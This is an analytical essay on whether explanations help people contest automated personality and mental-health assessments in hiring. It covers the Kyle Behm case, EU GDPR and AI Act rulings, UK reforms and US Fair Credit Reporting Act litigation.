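# Using explanations to contest automated psychological assessments: trust, compliance and accountability

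## Automated psychological assessment and the arguments for explaining it

Automated psychological assessment is the use of software to assign a person a score or class on a psychological trait or state, such as conscientiousness or depression. Employers use it to screen job applications, and researchers have built versions that look for signs of mental illness in what people write, buy or say. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* (Wiggleton-Little and Callender, 2023) traces the idea of personality testing at work to 1915, when a bureau at the Carnegie Institute of Technology set out to find a scientific way of choosing salespeople. Such testing spread quickly once job applications moved online and employers began to receive them in large volumes. In the Wall Street Journal article *Are Workplace Personality Tests Fair?*, Weber and Dwoskin (2014) reported an estimate that 60% to 70% of prospective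 American workers faced tests of personality, skills or thinking ability, up from 30% to 40% about five years earlier.

The vendor builds or sells the assessment system, the deployer, for example a supermarket chain, uses it on people, and the assessed person is the individual it scores. European data protection law calls the assessed person the "data subject" and uses "controller" for the body that decides why and how to process personal data. In hiring, the deployer is usually the controller. The same law defines "profiling" as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person.

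### From data to decision

Suppose a retailer buys software to find conscientious cashiers. Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the traits that most academic personality research now uses. Psychologists arrived at them by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers or descriptive words that tend to vary together across people. The other four traits are openness (roughly, curiosity and a taste for the new), extraversion (sociability, energy and assertiveness), agreeableness (warmth and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood, the opposite of emotional stability). Each trait is a scale on which everyone has a position.

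Nobody can observe a personality trait directly. Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers often want to predict a latent construct, something real or supposed that no instrument can measure directly, so they train on an observable proxy, which can diverge from the construct. For personality, the usual proxy is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves. One well-known Big Five questionnaire has 240 items, such as "I get irritated easily", and people mark how far they agree with each.

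The vendor therefore recruits people who fill in the questionnaire and also share another record, for example their card payments. Software turns each record into features, which are numbers such as how often a person pays for taxis. Training adjusts the model until the scores it computes from the features come close to the questionnaire scores. The vendor can then use the model to compute a conscientiousness score from a stranger's card payments, without the questionnaire.

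Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score can be used to make a decision. Weber and Dwoskin describe systems that sort applicants into red, yellow and green, with the scoring adjusted to suit the employer. Red applicants, and sometimes yellow ones, rarely get an interview. A manager at one testing company told them that automated tests could remove the least qualified 30% of applicants before anyone looked at a résumé. The cut-off depends partly on how many people the employer wants to interview.

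Many hiring tools use a simpler method. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), vendors typically ask a client's current employees to take the test, look for answers associated with good performance, such as hitting sales quotas, and then score applicants on how closely they resemble the successful staff. An applicant's report may still use a word like "optimism", even though the tool has computed the applicant's similarity to people the company already employs.

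The inputs vary. Questionnaires are the oldest. Employers use Big Five questionnaires as a first filter, while clinicians use inventories designed to detect mental illness. A newer source is the data people already generate through payments, Facebook likes and phone use. In *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021) predicted personality from bank transactions. They also mention systems that could give people with early signs of depression priority for medical aid. Some employers already run software on applicants' social media profiles. Video interviews add facial and vocal data. The Center for Democracy & Technology reported that over 100 employers were using a single vendor's facial analysis tool in 2020. One such tool analyzed facial expression, eye contact, vocal enthusiasm and vocabulary. Mental health researchers combine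 similar signals with what a patient says.

Language models can now do much of the reading involved in psychological assessment. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups them into models that interview people, models that infer traits from existing text such as diaries and posts, and models that combine text with speech or facial data. An employer could put a personality interview run by a chatbot at the start of a job application, and mental health researchers have used models to rate clients' engagement from therapy transcripts. Li and colleagues think the models are useful as auxiliary instruments under controlled conditions, but not yet fit to replace validated tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high.

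Two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity, apply to all of these systems. Reliability is whether repeated assessments of the same person give the same result. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular workplace test, has poor reliability. Wiggleton-Little and Callender cite research in which half the people who retook it five weeks later were assigned a different type. Validity is whether the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the trait for a particular use. A reliable test can still be invalid, just as bathroom scales give consistent readings but don't measure conscientiousness.

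### Kyle Behm's red score

In 2012 Kyle Behm, an engineering student at Mercer University in Georgia, applied online for hourly jobs at seven large companies, including Kroger, Home Depot and Lowe's. (Wiggleton-Little and Callender give the year as 2014, which is when the press reported the story.) All seven rejected him, although he had held similar jobs before. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months before the rejections. He did not tell Kroger about the diagnosis and was not legally required to.

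Kroger's application at the time included about 80 personality questions. Applicants had to agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, with statements such as "You are always cheerful" and "You have no big worries". Most people who fail a test like this never hear why, but Behm had a contact at his local store. A Kroger employee told him that he had scored red, which supposedly meant he might ignore customers when upset or angry. He also recognised some of the questions from a mental health assessment he had taken during his treatment, as the mathematician Cathy O'Neil recounts in Bloomberg View's *Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers* (2018).

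He seems to have known little more than that. The published accounts don't indicate that he learned which answers had counted against him, where the cutoff between red and yellow was, or what evidence linked cheerfulness to good service at a till. Testing firms treat their formulas as trade secrets. In a civil lawsuit, Kronos, which administered Kroger's test, was resisting a government attempt to obtain the company's internal validity studies.

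Behm's father, Roland, a retired corporate lawyer, contacted all seven companies. Most denied fault but suggested that they could find Kyle a suitable job if he agreed not to take legal action. Father and son instead filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They relied on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which restricts medical examinations before a job offer and bars selection criteria that screen out disabled people unless the employer can justify them as job-related and necessary to the business. O'Neil writes that all seven companies used the same test, but Weber and Dwoskin trace only Kroger's and PetSmart's tests to one maker, Unicru. If O'Neil is right, the seven rejections look more like the result of a single purchased test than seven independent judgments.

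The EEOC added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation, as the ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* also reported. Kroger had been under investigation since 2007. That year, Vicky Sandy applied for work at one of its West Virginia stores and took a 50-question Kronos test of friendliness and communication (Ellin, 2012, *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection*). Behm eventually settled with two companies. Wiggleton-Little and Callender (2023) believed that the EEOC's inquiry was still open. Lowe's changed its application process and announced the change jointly with a mental health law centre. Kroger cut its personality statements from about 80 to 12 and declined to say why. None of these accounts reports a finding on whether Behm's score was wrong.

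Behm received an explanation of sorts, the remark about ignoring customers, but it interpreted the colour without explaining how the software had reached it. His complaint relied instead on the questions, which he had seen, and on his memory of a clinical test. He also had a friend in the store and a lawyer in the family. Wiggleton-Little and Callender describe Lydia Brown, an autistic applicant who got none of the many jobs that required a personality test and still does not know whether the tests were the reason.

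Regulators can sometimes act without knowing why any one person failed a test. In a separate case, the EEOC found it probable that Best Buy's personality tests had adversely affected applicants by race and national origin between 2003 and 2010, and the company stopped using them without going to court. Group comparisons are harder for disability because conditions differ widely and many applicants do not disclose theirs, so a vendor or an agency may have no usable group to compare.

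### What explanation is supposed to achieve

An obvious remedy for Behm's difficulty is to make the software's reasons available. Ramon and colleagues argue for doing this with personality predictions. They distinguish global explanations, which describe a whole model (what kind of spending generally leads it to class someone as neurotic), from local ones, which describe one person's result (why it classed this customer as neurotic). They consider both useful because the models are so hard to read directly. Their example is an earlier study that predicted traits from Facebook likes. Its model could draw on 55,814 pages, of which the average user had liked 170. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the top predictors of high intelligence, but few people had liked that page, so it could account for only a few of the predictions.

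Their argument is partly about trust and compliance. Experts who can see what a model has learned can compare it with what psychologists already know, accept the model if the patterns make sense, and overrule it if they do not. Companies also face regulators and customers who want transparency. Ramon and colleagues further expect explanations to promote accountability by helping both experts and data subjects "validate, question, and improve" the models. But an explanation can provide one of these benefits without the others. A plausible explanation may raise trust in a model that does not warrant it, and a company might satisfy a disclosure rule with a document that no applicant could use.

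For people in Behm's position, the benefit that matters is contestation, which means challenging a past decision as wrong to have it reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish this from recourse, where a person takes the decision as given and changes something to do better next time. Recourse was always open to Behm, who told Weber and Dwoskin that he could have lied and given more agreeable answers but didn't think it was ethical.

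The idea that explanation makes contestation possible has respectable backing. Huang and Grote cite legal scholars who derive a right to explanation from the right to contest certain automated decisions under European law, and philosophers who ground it in people's interest in speaking up for themselves. Written out as an argument, it needs at least these premises:

1. The explanation describes what the model actually did.
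2. The assessed person can understand it.
3. If the assessment contains an error, the explanation would reveal it.
4. Someone with the power to change the result must hear the objection and act on it.

If these premises hold, explaining an assessment gives the person a way to overturn it when it is wrong. The following sections test the premises. The argument also depends on people knowing that a machine has assessed them and receiving an explanation, both of which happened for Behm only through a friend.

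Many explanation methods work post hoc, using only the data that went into the model and the predictions that came out. This makes them easy to apply to complicated systems, but their explanations could fit a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it produced them.

Researchers assume that people can understand explanations of AI systems, but they seldom check. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, cite a review which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI tested whether people could follow the explanations. They add that in mental health, researchers have mostly designed explanations for clinicians. Patients may be less able to use them, since acute distress makes new information harder to process and makes people more willing to accept what seems to come from an authority. However, Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations, which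 state what would have had to differ in a person's data for the result to change, use a kind of reasoning that children develop between about five and twelve.

The premise about revealing errors looks to me the most doubtful of the four, so it deserves an example.

If Behm had received a perfectly accurate local explanation, he would have learned that disagreeing with "You are always cheerful" had lowered his score. But the software had read his answer and applied its formula correctly. Any error lay in the belief that people who give such answers treat customers badly, and to show it he would have needed evidence about the test or about his own record at work. Behm thought his references could have supplied evidence about his record, had anyone called them. Huang and Grote are pessimistic for a related reason. They find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data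 or computation, and they note that the information a person needs for a challenge is often too complex for such explanations or outside their scope.

A defender of explanation seems right to reply that Behm's route depended on luck, and that even a modest explanation, given to every applicant, would let more people ask questions. But asking is only part of a challenge. Huang and Grote observe that contestation leaves the person the decision is about to find the error. Somebody must then be willing to look into it. Roland Behm contacted all seven companies, and most privately suggested a job in return for no legal action, which would have solved Kyle's problem but left the test in place for the next applicant.

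## What European law requires an explanation to contain

If Kyle Behm had applied to a European supermarket today, he could have demanded its reasons under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to volunteer this information, and Article 15(1)(h) lets the data subject ask for it. The duty certainly applies to the kind of decision that Article 22 restricts, and the words "at least in those cases" leave open whether it applies to others.

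Under Article 22, people have a right not to face solely automated decisions, such as those that rest on profiling alone, if the consequences for them are legal or similarly serious. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

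Employers will usually rely on the contract exception. In guidelines on profiling revised in 2018, the European data protection authorities accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applicants might need software to sift out irrelevant applications. This need is easier to accept when the software screens out applicants without a required driving licence than when it screens out those it rates as lacking cheerfulness. If no exception applies, the scoring is unlawful even if the employer explains it well.

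### When a score counts as a decision

Hiring seldom looks like the example in the recital. A vendor computes the score and sends it to the employer, where someone may click the button that sends the rejection. The vendor can then deny having made an automated decision because it only calculated the score, and the employer can deny it because a person was involved.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their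 weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The judges held that producing the score was already a decision under Article 22, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. They read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

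A personality score can play the same role. If applicants who score red almost never get an interview, producing the red score looks like the decision. This is harder to say of a yellow score, since some yellow applicants get interviews, and harder still of a score that a recruiter reads alongside a CV and references. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, questioned whether a score is a decision and noted that the Court had relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behaved. Other national courts will have to establish how other scores are used. A rejected applicant can do little to help them, because only the employer knows how many red applicants it interviewed.

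SCHUFA produces credit scores on its own account, which makes it a controller, but a hiring vendor often works on the employer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" under the GDPR. The employer then owes the explanation, even if it doesn't know how the model works, and Article 28 requires its contract with the vendor to oblige the vendor to help with such requests. A vendor that reuses applicants' answers to improve its own product becomes a controller, at least for that use, because it has chosen the purpose itself.

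### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They accepted a duty to explain how a system works in general (a global explanation), but not how it reached a particular decision (a local one). The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create rights. Legislators considered putting those words in a binding article but left them out.

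Wachter and her colleagues also made an argument about timing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people around the time it obtains their data, usually before there is a decision to explain, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and her colleagues thought it also required only a general description. On this reading, a retailer could send every applicant the same paragraph about its software.

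Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the information has to be meaningful to the data subject, for purposes that include contesting a decision under Article 22. They also doubted the sharp division between global and local explanations, because someone who understands how a model uses its inputs, and knows what those inputs were, can often work out why it gave a particular result.

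Defenders of a right to explanation had the stronger argument about the law's purpose, since a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to contest. But the GDPR's wording was ambiguous enough that companies could safely disclose very little until the CJEU ruled.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the Austrian court thought this was too little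 for her to understand how her score was produced.

That decision became final, but the firm gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

The information the firm had given CK included a score showing that she had very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. Anyone relying on the disclosure alone would have concluded that there was nothing to challenge.

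The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, so that she could see, for example, which ages the firm treated alike.

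The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the firm's account was true. The Vienna court agreed that she could not check it with anything less. It feared that without a check, a controller could supply false information and the right of access would be worthless.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU decided the main point against Wachter and her colleagues, ruling that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The judges reasoned largely from the article's purpose, as Selbst and Powles had. People who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it. The judges also read recital 71 as support for the binding article.

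The judges required the controller to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula does not meet this standard by itself (paragraph 59), and neither does a detailed description of every step. So sending CK only the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough. The controller must meet the standard even when the processing is complex (paragraph 61). The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used".

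People who build explanation tools have probably taken the most interest in paragraph 62. In it, the judges said only that the Vienna court could, for profiling of this kind, find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, in a paper first circulated in 2017.

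The retailer that scores cashiers from their card payments might comply by listing the payments it used, describing in plain words how they lowered the applicant's score, and adding that he would have passed with half as many taxi rides. The applicant could then notice that the taxi rides were his brother's, but he still wouldn't know whether taxi rides have anything to do with conscientiousness. CK's case did not raise that question. In SCHUFA, the CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors, but it treated this as a duty about how the system is run and did not require the explanation to show that the duty had been met.

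A simplified account that happens to match the outputs would not satisfy the words "actually applied" if the system had worked in some other way. The judges also held that if the firm had withheld the profile it sent to the phone company, CK could obtain that profile through her right of access. The firm would also have to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the one it had shown her. A job applicant can presumably insist on the score the employer saw, rather than a friendlier version prepared for applicants.

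SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both refused disclosure by citing trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR (paragraphs 74 to 76). A controller that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

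A test vendor could then no longer end a dispute by refusing to disclose its scoring key, but the applicant might never see the key and would depend on an official's reading of it. The judgment did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to check the firm's account against other people's scores. Her dispute was over a phone contract, and the Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court first found in her favour.

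### Correcting an inferred trait

An applicant who has seen the score may want it corrected. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data rectified and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. It is less obvious what it would mean to correct a conscientiousness score of 31 than to correct an address.

The nearest ruling is *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which a trainee accountant in Ireland asked for his script after failing an exam. The CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the concept covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. That reasoning also applies to a personality score. But Nowak could not use data protection law to correct his wrong answers. The court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate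 knew on the day, and a wrong answer does that accurately. The script would be inaccurate if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers or a comment did not record what the examiner thought.

If the ruling had applied to Behm, he could not have changed his answer afterwards to agree that he was always cheerful. He could have had the score corrected if the software had used another applicant's answers. The most important case lies between these two, where the software processes the right answers correctly but its score still misdescribes the person.

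An employer collects a conscientiousness score to learn how someone will behave at work, so under *Nowak*'s own test the applicant can argue that a score that misdescribes them is inaccurate, even if the software calculated it correctly. The vendor will answer that the score is only a probability. The data protection authorities' guidelines give the similar example of a medical practice's computer that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never falls ill, because it indicated only a raised risk. The authorities do say that the right to rectification covers profiles and scores, but for this patient they suggest adding a supplementary statement, such as one based on a more advanced test.

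A supplementary statement does not change the score. To have the score changed, the person would need evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), which concerned a refugee whose gender was recorded wrongly in a Hungarian register, the CJEU accepted that an authority may ask for the evidence reasonably needed to show that an entry is inaccurate. The refugee had medical certificates, but it is hard to think of a similar document that would prove someone is conscientious, other than a good reference from a previous job.

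### Whether a trait score is health data

The stronger legal objection may be that the employer should not have inferred the trait at all. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, since they may not get the job if they refuse.

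An inferred diagnosis of depression almost certainly falls under these rules. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the CJEU said that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer was enough. A vendor that reports an 80% likelihood of depression can therefore hardly avoid the rules by arguing that the diagnosis might be wrong.

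Whether a neuroticism score counts as health data is less clear. Most people who score above average are not ill, and if a statistical link with illness were enough, supermarket receipts would also be health data and Article 9 would cover nearly all personal data. But people with higher scores are at greater risk of depression and anxiety disorders, and the questions overlap with clinical ones. No CJEU ruling settles the question. The case for protection seems strongest where the vendor has borrowed items from a clinical instrument, as Behm suspected, or where the employer uses the score to avoid hiring people who might become unwell.

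If the score counts as health data, an employer that uses it to screen people automatically is probably breaking the law, even if it explains its decisions clearly. If the score counts as ordinary personality data, the employer may be able to use it but must provide an explanation. This gives vendors a reason to present the score as a measure of personality by calling the scale "emotional stability".

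### The AI Act's separate right

Both GDPR cases concerned decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

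The deployer owes this explanation, so a rejected applicant would write to the supermarket and not to the test vendor. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except for safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment systems, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services such as healthcare. It does not cover a bank that guesses its customers' personalities in order to sell them things. The Act exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people, which a personality test does by definition.

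Article 86 may require less explanation of a score than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does. An employer might satisfy it by writing that it used personality scores to remove the lowest-scoring 30% of applicants before a recruiter read the remaining applications, and that the applicant was in that group. This explains the system's role in the procedure, but it is unclear whether the employer must also say what lowered the applicant's score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR takes precedence for a fully automated rejection.

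It is hard to say when the right takes practical effect. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the high-risk regime. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, which the omnibus did not change, and 2 December 2027 as the date for the Annex III requirements. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that recruitment is among the uses subject to the later date.

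Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, and the omnibus did not amend it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the vendor's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, and the deployer's duty to tell people that such a system is being used on them. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would be asking about a system that the law does not yet classify as high-risk, and the employer could reply that it has no vendor documentation.

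Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the omnibus regulation, further units of the same type and model share the exemption. Read literally, this would let an employer keep using an old personality questionnaire after December 2027 without ever owing an Article 86 explanation, as long as the vendor made no significant change to the design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might find that refitting a test to each new client's staff changes its design, or that the exemption was never meant to cover Article 86, but neither point is settled. The European Commission has published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm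 DAC Beachcroft, advises vendors and deployers to keep preparing despite the delay.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, formal enforcement of the Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace and limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under them, a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work does not qualify for the medical exception.

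A video interview tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from her voice therefore looks unlawful. The ban does not cover a tool that infers enthusiasm from her cover letter, because text is not biometric data. It apparently also does not cover a tool that scores conscientiousness from the same interview video, because a lasting trait is not an emotion, though that tool would still be a high-risk recruitment system. This distinction is awkward because the two video tools may measure the same smiles and pauses and differ mainly in what the vendor calls the result.

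### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A separate omnibus proposal, not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted automated decisions. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make the contract exception much easier for employers to use. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure.

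The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the website that publishes GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

Another part of the Commission's proposal, which could affect rejected applicants more directly, would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who wants to see a score to bring a discrimination claim might first have to defend her motives. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection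 rights. Uber drivers have already used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. These removed the general prohibition, so a British employer can now reject applicants by software alone without showing contractual necessity or consent, provided it has some lawful basis for using their data and puts safeguards in place. The safeguards must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

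The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and applying that test requires considering how far profiling produced the decision. Like *SCHUFA*, this suggests that a decision may still count as solely automated when a manager merely signs off a list of red scores. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but are not bound by them, because both were decided after Brexit. A British applicant can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but it is less certain how much that includes.

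The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive data. A British employer may therefore automate rejections based on a low conscientiousness score, but needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest to do the same with an inferred depression score. It is unresolved whether neuroticism scores count as sensitive data. This now matters more in Britain than in the EU, because it determines whether an employer may automate decisions based on those scores freely or only under the old restrictions.

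## Rights to see and dispute a score in United States law

American law gives people no general right to an explanation like the one the CJEU found in the GDPR. The main protection for people who lose a job because of someone else's report on them is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal statute. It lets applicants see the report and dispute errors in it, but doesn't require anyone to explain how the report's author reached a conclusion.

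Congress was thinking of firms that collected gossip. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026), which opened a current lawsuit, recounts how the bill's sponsor described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital discord and adultery, and much of the material came from neighbours. The person described in such a file can check these claims and say which are false.

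### The Fair Credit Reporting Act in hiring

Suppose again that a retailer buys conscientiousness scores from a vendor that computes them from card payments. The FCRA applies if the score is a "consumer report". Such a report must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. It must bear on the person's credit or on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". Somebody must also use it, or expect to use it, to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or a few other things.

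A conscientiousness score concerns personal characteristics, and employment is one of the listed purposes. The purpose can decide a case. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) describes a ruling that a risk score for shop customers was not a consumer report because it had no bearing on their eligibility for credit, even though the firm that produced the score had called itself a consumer reporting agency.

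Some test vendors may not be consumer reporting agencies. An employer that writes and marks its own questionnaire supplies no report to anyone else. The FCRA also exempts reports that contain only information about "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. A federal appeals court applied this exemption to a laboratory's drug test in *Hodge v. Texaco* (1992). A vendor that scores only an applicant's answers to its own questionnaire, as in Kyle Behm's case, could argue that the exemption covers it too, but a vendor that buys card records from a bank could not.

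If the score is a consumer report, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before obtaining the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and get written permission. It must also certify to the agency that it will follow the rules.
2. Before rejecting the applicant even partly because of the report, the employer must send a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights.
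3. If the employer then goes ahead, it must send a second notice. In it the employer names the agency and states that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.
4. The applicant can dispute anything in the agency's file, free of charge. The agency has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more relevant information in the meantime. It must correct or delete whatever it finds to be inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, and report the result within five business days of finishing.

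The applicant sees the report before the rejection, when an objection could still change the employer's mind. But according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the employer has to wait only a "reasonable period of time" between the two notices. Many employers allow about five business days, and they don't have to keep the job open while the agency investigates. An applicant who wins the dispute on day 30 may therefore have already lost the job, although the corrected file could still help with later applications.

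The FCRA's rules on evidence are in one respect more favorable to the applicant than European law. Under *Deldits*, a person who wants a correction may have to supply proof, whereas an American agency must delete information that it cannot verify. For example, if the vendor's file lists taxi rides and the bank cannot confirm that the applicant took them, the vendor must delete them.

An applicant might make the same argument about the score, since there is no record of a person's true conscientiousness to check it against. Courts would probably reject it. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a case about a student loan, a federal appeals court held that the FCRA covers only inaccuracies that are "objectively and readily verifiable". A vendor could reply that a trait score is an estimate and cannot be inaccurate in that sense. Or it could rerun the model on the same data, get the same number and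 report the score as verified.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal through web pages run by Eightfold AI, a Californian company that sells recruitment software to more than 100 employers. She did not get an interview. On 20 January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, brought a class action claiming that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and ignores the duties of one. They also rely on a similar Californian statute, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act.

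Kistler and Bhaumik claim that Eightfold supplied reports on them without the required notice, permission, copy or chance to dispute. They do not have to prove that their scores were wrong. Nor do they have to prove bias, unlike the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against another vendor.

The main report is the Match Score, which employers use to rank applicants from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The complaint reconstructs the method from Eightfold's own publications. A language model compares the applicant's CV with the job description. Software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the applicant's resemblance to high-performing staff in the same role. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features into a prediction. Recruiters typically review only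 the applicants near the top of the ranking.

Most of these features describe an applicant's career rather than their personality. But Eightfold's privacy policy also mentions inferences about applicants' "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence", and Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes an allegation that the software labels people "team player" or "introvert". If the court treats the Match Score as a consumer report, it would be hard to argue that a similar vendor's personality score is not one.

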